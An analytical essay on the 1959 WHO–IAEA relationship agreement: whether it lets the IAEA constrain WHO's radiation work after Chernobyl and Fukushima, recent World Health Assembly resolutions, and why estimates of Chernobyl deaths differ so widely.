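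The consultation clause predates the quarrel between WHO and the IAEA over radiation safety in the spring of 1959, so it was not a concession WHO made in that quarrel. The IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958) shows that the agency's Board had approved the wording on 18 September 1958, months before the quarrel and before McCone spoke. The four passages that critics object to are the same in that draft as in the final agreement, apart from punctuation.

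The agreement did not make WHO subordinate to the IAEA. The duty to consult is mutual and makes no exception for the medical uses of radiation, so the IAEA has to consult WHO about its plans for hospitals. WHO also did not give up setting standards for public exposure. In Article I.2, it recognised the IAEA's responsibility for research on atomic energy and its development and use. IMCO went further in 1961, when it recognised that the IAEA's primary responsibility included safety standards "for protection of health". WHO had signed nothing so explicit, although Article I.2 refers to the IAEA's Statute, which gives the agency the job of setting such standards.

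### Who should decide how much radiation is acceptable?

This gap mattered in 1963, when the IAEA planned an expert panel on what radiation doses the public might acceptably receive in a reactor accident. Candau, still Director-General of WHO, insisted that radioactive pollution of the environment was part of WHO's responsibility for public health, and he objected to the panel in a letter to Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA. He thought it "particularly inappropriate" for an atomic energy agency to issue basic recommendations on acceptable public exposure. He argued that developing countries should not have to repeat the mistake of countries where the promoters of atomic energy had also been responsible for public health.

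Candau had identified the conflict of interest more than twenty years before Chernobyl, though he was also defending his organisation's territory. He complained that the IAEA was running health meetings in countries such as Senegal, Nigeria and Pakistan without regard to what they needed, which he thought was basic sanitation rather than nuclear medicine. The agency also wanted to classify hospitals that used radioactive materials as "small nuclear establishments", which would have brought part of their work under its authority.

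IAEA staff feared that WHO's expansion could cost the agency almost $1.4 million in 1964, about 60% of its budget under the UN's main programme of technical assistance. They argued that WHO was unable to do the agency's work, but admitted among themselves that WHO's name on rules made the rules more acceptable, especially in hospitals. WHO therefore had some power in the relationship, which is easy to forget if one sees the agreement only as a means of controlling WHO.

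The dispute also tests the veto reading, this time with WHO as the party that could have objected. WHO had a substantial interest in acceptable doses for the public, so if the consultation clause gave each side a veto, Candau could have used it to stop the panel. Instead he argued that WHO was the proper body to set the standards and appealed to Eklund to avoid duplication. Each organisation complained that the other had planned meetings without consulting it. Both acted as if the agreement entitled them to be consulted, but officials often avoid insisting on their full legal rights, so this is only modest evidence against the veto reading.

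Neither side had a decisive legal case on the substance. The IAEA could cite its Statute, and WHO could cite its Constitution and the reservation in Article I.2. The agreement gave neither organisation the final word on public exposure. The two men were still exchanging letters about their organisations' roles in November 1964.

Senior officials of both organisations reached a supplementary understanding in 1966. According to a footnote in the UN Economic and Social Council's review, it refined the procedures for prior consultation, particularly for requests for help from individual countries, joint meetings, and research projects of common interest, such as the IAEA's work on radioactive isotopes in medicine. The first two had been among the main complaints of 1963. The footnote does not mention any requirement for either side to obtain the other's consent. It also does not mention who should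 set exposure levels for the public, the question on which Candau had objected most strongly.

The 1959 text has not changed. The IAEA's index of these agreements, *The Texts of the Agency's Relationship Agreements with Specialized Agencies*, lists later additions for IMCO and the UN Industrial Development Organization but no revision of WHO's agreement. WHO still includes the agreement in the 49th edition of its *Basic Documents*. Under Article XII, either organisation can request a revision at any time.

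## Has the agreement kept WHO from acting on radiation?

WHO may have treated the IAEA's objections as final even though the 1959 agreement does not make them so. IndependentWHO, a coalition of health and anti-nuclear groups, has pressed this charge hardest. From 27 April 2007, it held a vigil of one to three people outside WHO's headquarters in Geneva from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every working day, according to IPS's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (2011). The coalition wanted WHO to revise the agreement. In the 2024 article *A spy in Vienna*, Gunter still accuses the IAEA of imposing a "gag order" on WHO but notes that the vigils have ended.

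WHO has given much the same reply since February 2001, when it posted a statement on its website. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German foundation that sides with the campaigners, quotes WHO as denying that the agreement implies "a submission of one organization to the authority of the other".

Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, met the campaigners on 4 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima accident. *Nuclear Threat Draws WHO and Civil Society Closer* (Capdevila, 2011) reported that she told them the IAEA had no decisive influence on what WHO did. Alison Katz, one of the campaigners, said they had heard the same thing four or five years earlier. But Chan also said that she did not believe the lowest official count of Chernobyl deaths, and that no dose of radiation was harmless. *Radioaktive Strahlung immer gefährlich* (Zumach, 2011), an article for the Berlin newspaper taz, presented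 the second remark as a reversal of WHO's position. The linear no-threshold model, on which international radiation standards rest, already implies that every dose carries some risk, so the remark was less of a reversal than it seemed.

The coalition asked Chan for a commission of experts with no ties to the nuclear industry, and for an amendment putting WHO in charge of coordinating work on the health effects of radiation. It sent its main proposal to the diplomatic missions in Geneva. Cuba offered to second it, but no government would put it forward. In 2000 NIRS had asked for narrower changes. It wanted WHO to be free to start studies without the IAEA's consent. It also wanted the confidentiality clause to exclude anything relevant to health or environmental risk, which would have closed a gap in the agreement.

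### The slow start after Chernobyl

In June 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, a team of experts toured the contaminated area for WHO. IndependentWHO claims, according to Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy*, that WHO waited five years, which is wrong, but the visit does WHO little credit. The experts said they would have set the lifetime dose limit for relocation two or three times as high as the Soviet government's 350 millisieverts. One of them, Pierre Pellerin, ran France's radiation protection service, and another, Dan Beninson, came from Argentina's atomic energy commission. Nobody had to restrain these experts, because they were already more reassuring than the government they had come to advise. WHO had been drawing its radiation specialists from national nuclear bodies since the 1950s.

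An article in Third World Resurgence argues that WHO should have taken the lead in informing the public straight after the Chernobyl accident. It blames the lack of information for delays in handing out iodine tablets and for contaminated food. WHO's European office did call experts together in Copenhagen within ten days, but WHO cannot send doctors into a country without an invitation, and the Soviet authorities kept most of their measurements and medical records secret for three years.

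*Appeal by health professionals for independence of the World Health Organization*, by Baum, Beretta-Piccoli and colleagues, infers that the IAEA took over work that the Soviet health minister had offered to WHO. It cites a chronology that WHO printed for a conference in 1995. The minister invited WHO to set up an aid project at the beginning of 1990, and the IAEA completed its International Chernobyl Project in May 1991. However, the Soviet government had asked the IAEA for this study in October 1989, before the minister approached WHO.

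WHO also set up its own project, the International Programme on the Health Effects of the Chernobyl Accident (IPHECA), funded largely by Japan. The appeal blames the IAEA for putting tooth decay ahead of genetic damage, but the dental study in Belarus was part of IPHECA. NIRS more reasonably complains that IPHECA ended just when some of the slower cancers would have started to appear. Finding those cancers takes decades of steady funding, which programmes that depend on donations seldom get.

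In the months after the accident, governments also agreed on two treaties about reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. WHO is a full party to both, but the IAEA is the focal point, as WHO's *International framework for response* explains. The treaties therefore put the IAEA at the centre of the response to an emergency, and revising the 1959 agreement would not change them. But the Swiss academic Jean Ziegler went too far when he told IPS that WHO regards the victims of a nuclear accident as the IAEA's responsibility alone.

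### Two conferences and Nakajima's remark

In November 1995 about 700 people attended a WHO conference in Geneva on the health consequences of Chernobyl. The organisers promised to publish the proceedings by March 1996. According to Zumach, WHO had published only twelve of more than 700 conference documents by 2011. It had published only a short summary of a second conference, held jointly with the IAEA in Kyiv in 2001. In 2009 The Guardian disputed a WHO spokesman's claim that the proceedings had already been published. WHO had released part of the material, including a scientific report on IPHECA's results in 1996, but the campaigners wanted all the papers and the discussions that followed them.

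Chan promised to look into why the 2001 proceedings had not appeared, according to The Independent's *UN health agency upholds research on nuclear radiation*. Neither WHO nor the campaigners seem to have published an answer.

The campaigners' best witness on the 1995 papers is Hiroshi Nakajima, who was WHO's Director-General at the time. He gave an interview to Swiss Italian television in 2001, three years after leaving office. According to Baum and colleagues, he confirmed that the papers had remained unpublished because of the legal relations between WHO and the IAEA. According to Zumach, he confirmed that the IAEA had insisted that they not be published and had cited the agreement. Zumach's account is more serious because it describes the IAEA using the agreement to stop a publication. Campaigners usually quote Nakajima as saying that the organisations were formally equal but that the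 IAEA had authority in atomic affairs because it reported to the Security Council.

Nakajima had run WHO for ten years and was speaking against its official position, so his remark deserves weight. But blaming the IAEA also excused his own failure to publish. His legal reasoning was wrong. The IAEA reports mainly breaches of safeguards to the Security Council, and this gives it no power over WHO. The confidentiality clause does not apply either, because speakers had already presented these papers to an audience of hundreds.

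Even if the IAEA did cite the agreement, WHO could have published anyway. The remark is much stronger evidence that WHO deferred to the IAEA than that the agreement required it to. A Director-General who believed that the IAEA outranked WHO on atomic matters might well have deferred without checking the agreement.

Even without the proceedings, the speakers could still send their work to journals. The missing proceedings probably did most harm to researchers from Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, many of whom had few other ways to reach readers abroad.

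### The shrinking radiation staff

WHO had very few radiation experts left by the time of Fukushima. Zumach reported that WHO had closed its headquarters' radiobiology department two years earlier, under pressure from government and private donors, and that one radiobiologist remained. The journalist Wladimir Tchertkoff, who had made seven television documentaries about Chernobyl, told IPS that WHO had five people working on the subject, only two of them with degrees. The two figures may cover different jobs. WHO did not reply when IPS asked about the campaigners' accusations, but Chan reportedly admitted to the campaigners that WHO had almost no expertise of its own left.

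Zumach does not name the donors or explain what they wanted. Governments with nuclear industries may have wanted WHO to avoid the subject, or donors may have preferred to pay for vaccines. Most of WHO's income comes from voluntary contributions, often for purposes that the donor chooses, so WHO's work on a subject can end for lack of donor interest, even if nobody opposes it.

Whatever the cause, the loss of staff makes WHO dependent on others, because an organisation with one radiobiologist can hardly check a long technical document from the IAEA. In 2012 WHO's secretariat asked its Executive Board to "note" the revised International Basic Safety Standards, the main global rules on radiation protection. The IAEA had led the work on them. According to notes by the People's Health Movement, a member of IndependentWHO, the secretariat added the item to the agenda late and told the Board that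 noting the document now would make further discussion unnecessary. Norway complained that the document was 300 pages long and only in English.

Chan also defended WHO's decision not to publish the Fukushima measurements it regularly received from the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban. An Austrian institute with access to the same data had concluded in March 2011 that much more radioactivity was escaping than the Japanese authorities had announced. According to Zumach, Chan said WHO would publish the figures only if they showed dangerous levels, and that she alone would decide whether they did. This was a poor policy, since people near a damaged reactor also want to know when readings are safe, but by her own account the decision was hers and not the IAEA's.

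### What WHO published all the same

Keith Baverstock was WHO's radiation adviser for Europe when he signed the 1992 letter to *Nature* about thyroid cancer in Belarus. Any hostility he met from IAEA officials did not prevent its publication. But he worked for WHO's European office, which has its own director and some independence from headquarters in Geneva, so the letter does not show that headquarters would have been as willing to speak out.

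According to The Guardian, WHO dismissed Baverstock in 2003 after he warned his managers that the accepted risk models understated the dangers of radiation. He based the warning on new studies of nuclear test veterans and of soldiers exposed to depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung says that WHO censored him and he left. He published his paper in a journal in 2005. Both accounts come from critics of WHO, and neither cites evidence that the IAEA asked for his removal. If they are accurate, WHO suppressed a minority view on its own initiative, perhaps because most specialists rejected it.

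WHO's advice on iodine tablets is better evidence of its independence. The tablets fill the thyroid with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind. WHO's *Guidelines for Iodine Prophylaxis following Nuclear Accidents* (1999) advised governments to consider giving them to children at an expected thyroid dose of 10 milligrays, a tenth of the level in the international safety standards that WHO and the IAEA had both sponsored and that were then in force.

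Zumach reports that the deputy head of WHO's radiation department later failed to get lower iodine limits adopted because the IAEA and France objected. This is the most specific allegation of IAEA interference in WHO's technical work, but no published document supports it, and France's part in it suggests that a government also applied pressure. WHO's slides for a meeting in Helsinki (WHO, 2016) show that it issued its first iodine guidelines in 1989 and revised them in 1999 because of the thyroid cancers. Since then it has covered the subject in many joint publications with the IAEA. These need the approval of both organisations, so WHO may have lost some of the freedom it used in 1999.

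The same problem affected the best-known report on Chernobyl. WHO's *Health Effects of the Chernobyl Accident and Special Health Care Programmes* (2006) reviewed twenty years of research for the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN organisations and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, the three worst-affected countries. WHO coordinated the Forum's expert group on health and the IAEA coordinated the one on the environment, according to conference proceedings that the IAEA published, though the Guardian calls the Forum "IAEA-dominated". The Forum then approved both groups' reports as the common position of all its members. This required every member's consent, so the IAEA had more power over a health report than the 1959 agreement gives it, and the three governments had the same power.

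In 2013 WHO published its own assessment of the health risks from Fukushima. It estimated how much the radiation would raise the lifetime cancer risk of people in the most contaminated places outside the 20-kilometre evacuation zone. The increases were largest for people exposed as infants:

| Cancer | Sex | Increase over the normal lifetime risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid | Girls | Up to about 70% |
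| Leukaemia | Boys | About 7% |
| Breast | Girls | About 6% |
| All solid tumours | Girls | About 4% |

The figure for thyroid cancer looks alarming because the disease is rare. It means a girl's lifetime risk would rise from about 0.75% to about 1.25%. For most of Fukushima prefecture and the rest of Japan, WHO expected no observable increase.

Japan's environment ministry objected that WHO's assessment exaggerated the risk by assuming that people in some contaminated areas stayed for four months, when many had left sooner. Alex Rosen, a German paediatrician in the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), thought it understated the risk, partly by leaving out people who had lived within 20 kilometres of the plant. Where data were missing, WHO had chosen cautious assumptions, which produced a 70% increase in a childhood risk. An organisation trying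 to please the promoters of nuclear power would probably not have chosen them.

A year later UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, expected the accident to cause no significant change in cancer rates. Rosen accused it of exploiting the fact that a tumour does not show what caused it. Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, wrote that "the truth may not have been fully told" about either Chernobyl or Fukushima, and that WHO had a duty to find it. UNSCEAR reports to the UN General Assembly, although the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung places it under the IAEA.

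The foundation also describes agreements between the IAEA, Japan's foreign ministry, Fukushima prefecture and the prefecture's medical university, under which no party may publish another's confidential information without consent. If the prefecture gave the IAEA confidential measurements under such an agreement, the IAEA would not have to share them with WHO.

### Veto, deference or something else?

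All of these episodes could have more than one cause. The causes would leave different traces in the files:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Formal veto | A letter from the IAEA citing the consultation clause, after which WHO drops a study it had planned |
| Informal deference | WHO memos in which staff shelve or soften plans because they expect the IAEA to object |
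| Pressure from governments | Governments resisting WHO's work even where the IAEA has little at stake, or tying money to it |
| Lack of money | Similar cuts to other WHO programmes that donors neglect |
| Scientific disagreement | Experts with no ties to either organisation holding the same view, and changing it as data arrive |

No published document shows the IAEA using the consultation clause to stop a WHO study. The campaigners would have good reason to publish one, but they rely on the wording of the clause, Nakajima's interview and the missing proceedings. The lack of such a document is evidence against a formal veto, since even a successful objection would normally leave letters and minutes, and former WHO staff such as Baverstock have been willing to speak out. It is much weaker evidence against deference, because an official who expects the IAEA to object may never propose the study.

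WHO has reasons to avoid a quarrel with the IAEA. In a statement to the 2023 World Health Assembly, the IAEA listed joint work with WHO on cancer control, radiation safety for patients, emergency planning and diseases that spread from animals. Many poor countries get help with radiotherapy through this partnership. A WHO official might reasonably decide that the partnership mattered more than a dispute about Chernobyl, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that decision from obedience to a veto.

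Scientific disagreement probably explains most of the delay over thyroid cancer, since independent researchers shared the early doubts. Lack of money is a likely reason for the loss of staff, although the donors' motives remain unclear. Deference to the IAEA is the best explanation for why the 1995 conference papers went unpublished, if Nakajima meant what campaigners say he meant. A researcher with access to WHO's files on the conference could test this by looking for any letter from the IAEA and for the reasons WHO staff gave one another at the time.

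Governments can also limit WHO's work without the IAEA's involvement. In 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, although the main nuclear powers objected. The Court declined to answer in 1996. It accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons but ruled that their legality was outside WHO's functions. This formal limit on WHO's work was unrelated to the 1959 agreement.

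### The 2025 vote on nuclear war

WHO published reports on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987, and another on nuclear weapons in 1993. Its mandate to work on the subject lapsed in 2020, according to *The WHO Resolution on the Effects of Nuclear War on Public Health*, a letter by three supporters of a new mandate. IPPNW proposed the new mandate in 2024, and Pacific island states and Kazakhstan led the effort to adopt it.

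In February 2025, a draft before WHO's Executive Board still had square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around its main request, that WHO update the three old reports. WHO's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) shows that by 19 May the brackets were gone and the request was still there. The sponsors had given up the mention of nuclear weapons alongside nuclear war in the title, and the Director-General would report in 2029 instead of 2027. But the 1993 report on nuclear weapons was still among those to be updated, which mattered to countries where other powers had tested bombs. Under both drafts, WHO was to cooperate with other international organisations "in accordance with their respective mandates", and neither draft mentioned the IAEA.

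The Assembly adopted the resolution, WHA78.28, on 26 May. The supporters' letter gives the vote as 86 in favour, 14 against and 28 abstentions, while *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) gives 84 in favour. Russia and North Korea led the opposition, and Britain, France and Germany also voted against. China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. The British delegate, speaking for about 16 European countries, said everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating. Britain also thought that WHO, which was short of money, would duplicate a study the UN General Assembly had ordered in 2024. India doubted that WHO was the right forum.

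WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that "a constant reminder would also be important" and that WHO could do the work cheaply with other UN bodies. WHO had put the extra cost at $330,000 over four years, so the budget was a weak reason to vote no.

Three nuclear-armed members of the Security Council voted against a modest literature review, and none of the objections reported by Fletcher or in the letter relied on the IAEA's rights. This makes pressure from governments a more credible explanation for WHO's caution elsewhere, although the vote did not directly test the 1959 agreement, which concerns peaceful uses of atomic energy.

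### WHO's "principal role" in 2026

A year later, on 23 May 2026, the Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.13 on radiation in general. It affirms "WHO's principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health", in collaboration with the IAEA and other bodies. WHO's *Radiation and health* (2026) contains the final text. The resolution covers ionising radiation, the kind that reactors and X-ray machines produce, and non-ionising radiation, such as ultraviolet light and radio waves.

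WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) calls this resolution the Assembly's first on radiation and health. It is the first to cover both kinds of radiation together, but its footnotes list earlier resolutions on parts of the subject, starting with one on radiation in 1960. The Assembly therefore kept giving WHO work on radiation after approving the agreement with the IAEA.

WHO's member states have now claimed a principal role for WHO, a claim similar to the one Candau made to the IAEA as Director-General in 1963. It has little legal effect because it is in the preamble, the resolution does not mention the 1959 agreement, and the Assembly cannot bind the IAEA. WHO's role in "guidance" can also coexist with the IAEA's power to set safety standards. If the guidance and standards conflict, governments still have no rule for choosing between them.

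The instructions to the Director-General may matter more. He must map the organisations working on radiation and health, with their mandates and roles, "highlighting in particular WHO's mandate" and identifying gaps. He must also continue to promote research on the health effects of radiation and to work with the IAEA and others to harmonise standards and share data. An accurate map would have to describe the overlap that the 1959 agreement left unresolved, including the question of who should decide how much radiation the public may receive.

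WHO's account of the day mentions no opposition to the resolution. The chair of the International Commission on Radiological Protection went to Geneva to support it, according to the commission's *Chair Werner Rühm Attends World Health Assembly to Support Resolution* (2026). The equivalent commission for non-ionising radiation, ICNIRP, welcomed it in *WHO Resolution on Radiation Protection* (2026). The IAEA appears to have made no public comment.

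WHO may struggle to pay for the work. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026) describes a shrinking WHO budget, Argentina's withdrawal and the first Assembly without the United States, which had not paid its dues. The Director-General must report on the mapping in 2028 and recommend further action "as appropriate". He or a member state could then propose revising the 1959 agreement, though no member state was willing to in 2011.

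## Why do estimates of Chernobyl deaths differ so widely?

Critics who think the IAEA shaped WHO's science often cite the death toll from Chernobyl. In September 2005 the two organisations announced that radiation from the accident could eventually kill up to 4,000 people. Other estimates run from 9,000 to 985,000. Those up to about 60,000 differ mainly because researchers disagree about whom to count and how dangerous small doses are. The 985,000 figure comes from a different method.

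Doctors can identify only a few of the people killed by the accident. Two workers died at the time of the explosion, and 28 other plant workers and firefighters died within months. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a news release issued jointly with the IAEA and the UN Development Programme, directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005, almost all of them among rescue workers. It also reported about 4,000 cases of thyroid cancer, mostly in people exposed as children, nine of whom had died. For most other cancers, researchers can only estimate how many cases the radiation will cause.

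### Two totals from one table

The 4,000 came from the Chernobyl Forum. UN organisations and the governments of the three worst-affected countries set up the Forum in early 2003 to produce "authoritative consensual statements" on the accident's effects, according to the IAEA's conference proceedings. For cancer deaths, the Forum's health experts relied on a 1996 forecast by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues. Cardis's team had applied the cancer risks seen in atomic bomb survivors to the average dose in each exposed group.

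The forecast appears in a July 2005 draft of the Forum's health report. Fairlie and Sumner (2006) reprinted the figures in *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*. Rebecca Harms, a German Green member of the European Parliament, had commissioned the two British scientists to check the Forum's work.

| Group | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Predicted cancer deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
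| Emergency workers, 1986–87 | 200,000 | 100 | 2,200 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 | 160 |
| Residents of the most contaminated areas | 270,000 | 50 | 1,600 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6,800,000 | 7 | 4,970 |

Without the last row, the total is 3,960, which the news release rounded to 4,000. With that row, it is 8,930, which WHO's final report in 2006 rounded to 9,000. Both totals cover the lifetimes of the people exposed and use the same dose data and method. The larger total was already in the draft six weeks before the news release, and the IAEA itself had published Cardis's forecast in 1996, so WHO's higher figure did not reflect newly discovered deaths.

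### Dose times risk

The emergency workers make a simple example. Their collective dose was 200,000 people × 0.1 sieverts, or 20,000 person-sieverts. The usual estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), according to OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*, a report by the Nuclear Energy Agency. So:

20,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 1,000 deaths

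The Forum's table gives 2,200 deaths, which implies a risk of 11% per sievert. The risk was about that high for the atomic bomb survivors, but they received their dose in an instant. The ICRP halves the figure because animal and cell experiments suggest that the same dose does less harm when it is spread over months or years. The US National Academy of Sciences' BEIR VII committee divided it by 1.5 instead. Cardis's 1996 forecast did not reduce it at all. WHO did not use the ICRP's standard coefficient, which would have halved its estimate.

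Counting more people raises the total further. The best-known worldwide dose estimate is by Burton Bennett, who was scientific secretary of UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, and later chaired the Chernobyl Forum. Bennett plotted measured deposits of radioactive caesium against distance from the plant, used the resulting curve to fill in places without measurements, and converted the deposits into doses. The total was 600,000 person-sieverts, of which 36% fell on the former Soviet Union, 53% on the rest of Europe and 11% on the rest of the Northern Hemisphere. Multiplying these doses by a low and a high coefficient gives:

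| Population | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths at 5% per sievert | Deaths at 10% per sievert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former Soviet Union | 216,000 | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| All of Europe, including the former Soviet Union | 534,000 | 26,700 | 53,400 |
| Northern Hemisphere | 600,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The bottom row is TORCH's estimate of 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide over all future time. Even the low end is more than seven times the Forum's 4,000, yet Fairlie and Sumner got their range by multiplying a dose estimate from Bennett, the Forum's chairman, by ordinary risk coefficients. They complained, with some reason, that the Forum's environmental report did not mention Bennett's estimate. In a 2016 update, Fairlie used a lower UNSCEAR figure of 400,000 person-sieverts and a risk of 10% per sievert to get 40,000 deaths. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing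 the Chernobyl death toll* calls 10% the "currently accepted" risk, but the ICRP still uses about half that.

In 2006 Cardis and a larger team produced a separate estimate for Europe. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, a briefing by Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2018), describes the method. The team estimated average doses for 570 million people in 40 countries, country by country, and region by region in the worst-affected areas. They then used the BEIR VII risk models to project about 16,000 deaths up to 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.

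Adding more than 560 million people to the forecast raised it only from 9,000 deaths to 16,000, partly because the average European received only about half a millisievert from Chernobyl in twenty years, compared with some 20 from natural sources. The later forecast also used a lower risk per sievert. Half a millisievert for each of 570 million people is 285,000 person-sieverts, so 16,000 deaths implies a risk of between 5 and 6% per sievert, half that of the 1996 forecast. Because the two forecasts differ in method as well as scope, subtracting one from the other does not give the number of deaths in the rest of Europe. The team expected at least half of the extra cancers to occur in Belarus, Ukraine and the most contaminated parts of Russia.

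### How Yablokov reached 985,000

The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov distrusted calculations based on dose. Soviet authorities had kept data secret in the first years, few people had their individual doses measured, and radiation might kill in other ways than by cancer. Yablokov, in *Mortality after Chernobyl*, a chapter of a book written with Vassily and Alexey Nesterenko, compared death rates instead. Six contaminated Russian provinces had about 60,400 more deaths between 1990 and 2004 than one would expect from the rates in six cleaner provinces nearby. Yablokov attributed the whole difference to Chernobyl, derived a death rate from it, and extended that rate to other populations:

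| Population | Extra deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths to 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.65 million in contaminated parts of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine | 37.5 | 212,000 |
| 750,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and others who had moved away | 34 | 25,500 |
| 10 million in the more contaminated parts of other European countries | 17 | 170,000 |
| 150 million elsewhere in Europe | 1.7 | 255,000 |
| 190 million outside Europe | 1.7 | 323,000 |

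Three-quarters of the total comes from the last three rows, for which Yablokov used no death records. He assumed the risk was half as high in the more contaminated parts of western Europe as near Chernobyl, and a tenth of that elsewhere.

Yablokov's starting rate of 34 extra deaths per 1,000 people is also doubtful. The six provinces had 7.4 million inhabitants, so 60,400 extra deaths is about 8 per 1,000. Yablokov appears to have divided by 1.79 million instead, the number of people in contaminated parts of European Russia. That would be right only if all the extra deaths were among those people.

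The assumed death rates look extreme when applied to natural radiation. If half a millisievert kills 1.7 people in 1,000, the risk is 340% per sievert, 68 times the ICRP's figure. On a linear scale, the 20 millisieverts that Europeans receive from nature in twenty years would kill 68 in every 1,000, or about a third of all who die in that time. Yablokov could reply that radioactive particles inside the body are more harmful than standard dose estimates allow. Fairlie and Sumner accept that the estimates for some of these substances could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but even a tenfold error would leave the assumed risk nearly seven times the ICRP's figure.

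Mikhail Balonov was Yablokov's most prominent critic, and Atomic Insights' *Devastating review of Yablokov's Chernobyl* reprints his review in full. Balonov accepted the complaint about Soviet secrecy but said the death toll was closer to science fiction than to science. Health care and living standards collapsed across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, and Balonov argued that simply comparing regions cannot separate the effects of radiation from those of the collapse. He also cited Russian registry data showing that clean-up workers died at a lower rate than other Russians of the same age and sex. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the workers had to be reasonably fit to be sent to Chernobyl.

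Balonov had worked for the IAEA and served as the Forum's scientific secretary, and Atomic Insights is a pro-nuclear blog. But people without those ties made similar objections. Fairlie, who welcomed the book, thought it had not looked closely enough at why men's lives had become so much shorter in both contaminated and uncontaminated areas. Jargin, in *Overestimation of Chernobyl consequences*, called the book's information poorly substantiated and complained that it relied on newspapers and websites. Cardis and colleagues found that adult cancer deaths had risen in Belarus and Ukraine, but so had deaths from other causes, which makes radiation an unlikely explanation.

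Some of the excess deaths may still be due to the accident. The Forum described relocation as deeply traumatic for some 350,000 people and called the damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem. People who drink more or neglect their health because they think they are doomed can die early without having received a dangerous dose. The predictions of 4,000 to 60,000 deaths include only cancers caused by radiation, so they exclude these early deaths.

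### Do very small doses kill?

About two-thirds of the deaths TORCH predicts would occur outside the former Soviet Union, among people whose doses were mostly far below those from natural radiation. Whether these deaths are real depends on whether the linear no-threshold model is correct, and studies of the fallout can hardly test it. *Cancer Incidence of Finnish Sami* describes a study by Kurttio and colleagues of 2.1 million people in Finland, which found no link between Chernobyl fallout and cancer. But the linear model would predict only about 50 deaths among them even if each had received half a millisievert, too few for the study to detect reliably.

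Extra cancer deaths would also be hard to detect closer to the plant. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports on 360,700 people from contaminated parts of Ukraine, whose average external dose was 22 millisieverts. By 2016 they had developed about 27,000 cancers. Researchers found no overall excess of solid tumours, but they found 450 thyroid cancers where they expected about 348. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the model predicts some 400 extra cancer deaths in this group over a lifetime. A small change in diagnosis or record-keeping could hide that many.

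Some specialists conclude that such deaths should not be counted. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2000) proposed ignoring collective dose below a practical threshold of 0.2 to 0.5 sieverts for doses received slowly. This would also remove most of the 4,000 deaths in the Forum's table, since even the emergency workers averaged only 0.1 sieverts. The Forum did not adopt the threshold, although the IAEA was one of its leading members.

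Since then, the evidence from people exposed to low doses has mostly favoured the linear model, or something close to it. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues published an analysis of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray of accumulated dose, and the increase per gray was at least as steep when they looked only at doses below 0.1 gray. In 2025 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues reported on 3.7 million North American children and found more blood cancers among those who had received more radiation from medical scans. The first study lacked smoking data for most workers, and in the second, some children may have been scanned because of an illness that already made cancer more likely. Neither study measured the effect of doses as low as the few hundredths of a millisievert that people outside Europe received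 on average from Chernobyl.

Most radiation protection bodies still use the linear model to set dose limits, where caution is reasonable. But since 2007 the ICRP has advised against using it to estimate deaths from very small doses across large populations, and UNSCEAR takes much the same view. On that advice, the Forum's figures for the most exposed groups are usable as rough predictions, while TORCH's worldwide total is better read as the number of deaths to expect if the model holds even at very low doses.

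The model has also become a political issue. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on it, as part of an effort to speed up reactor licensing. Governments that want more nuclear power have an interest in a threshold, whether or not the science supports one.

### Did the IAEA lower WHO's figure?

For the three worst-affected countries, WHO estimated 9,000 deaths. Bennett's doses give 10,800 at a risk of 5% per sievert and 21,600 at 10%, and the Belarusian researcher Mikhail Malko estimated 22,000. Some of the gap is still due to scope, because WHO counted only people in contaminated areas, while the other figures cover whole countries. WHO's figure is therefore at the low end of the dose-based estimates but not outside them.

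Bodies independent of the IAEA do not consistently produce higher estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures imply 14,000 deaths worldwide, about half of TORCH's lowest estimate. The US Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, predicted 28,000 in 1987. Cardis worked for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which belongs to WHO, but her European study had co-authors from Oxford, the US National Cancer Institute and the Danish Cancer Society, among others. They described their results as consistent with the 1996 forecast that WHO used.

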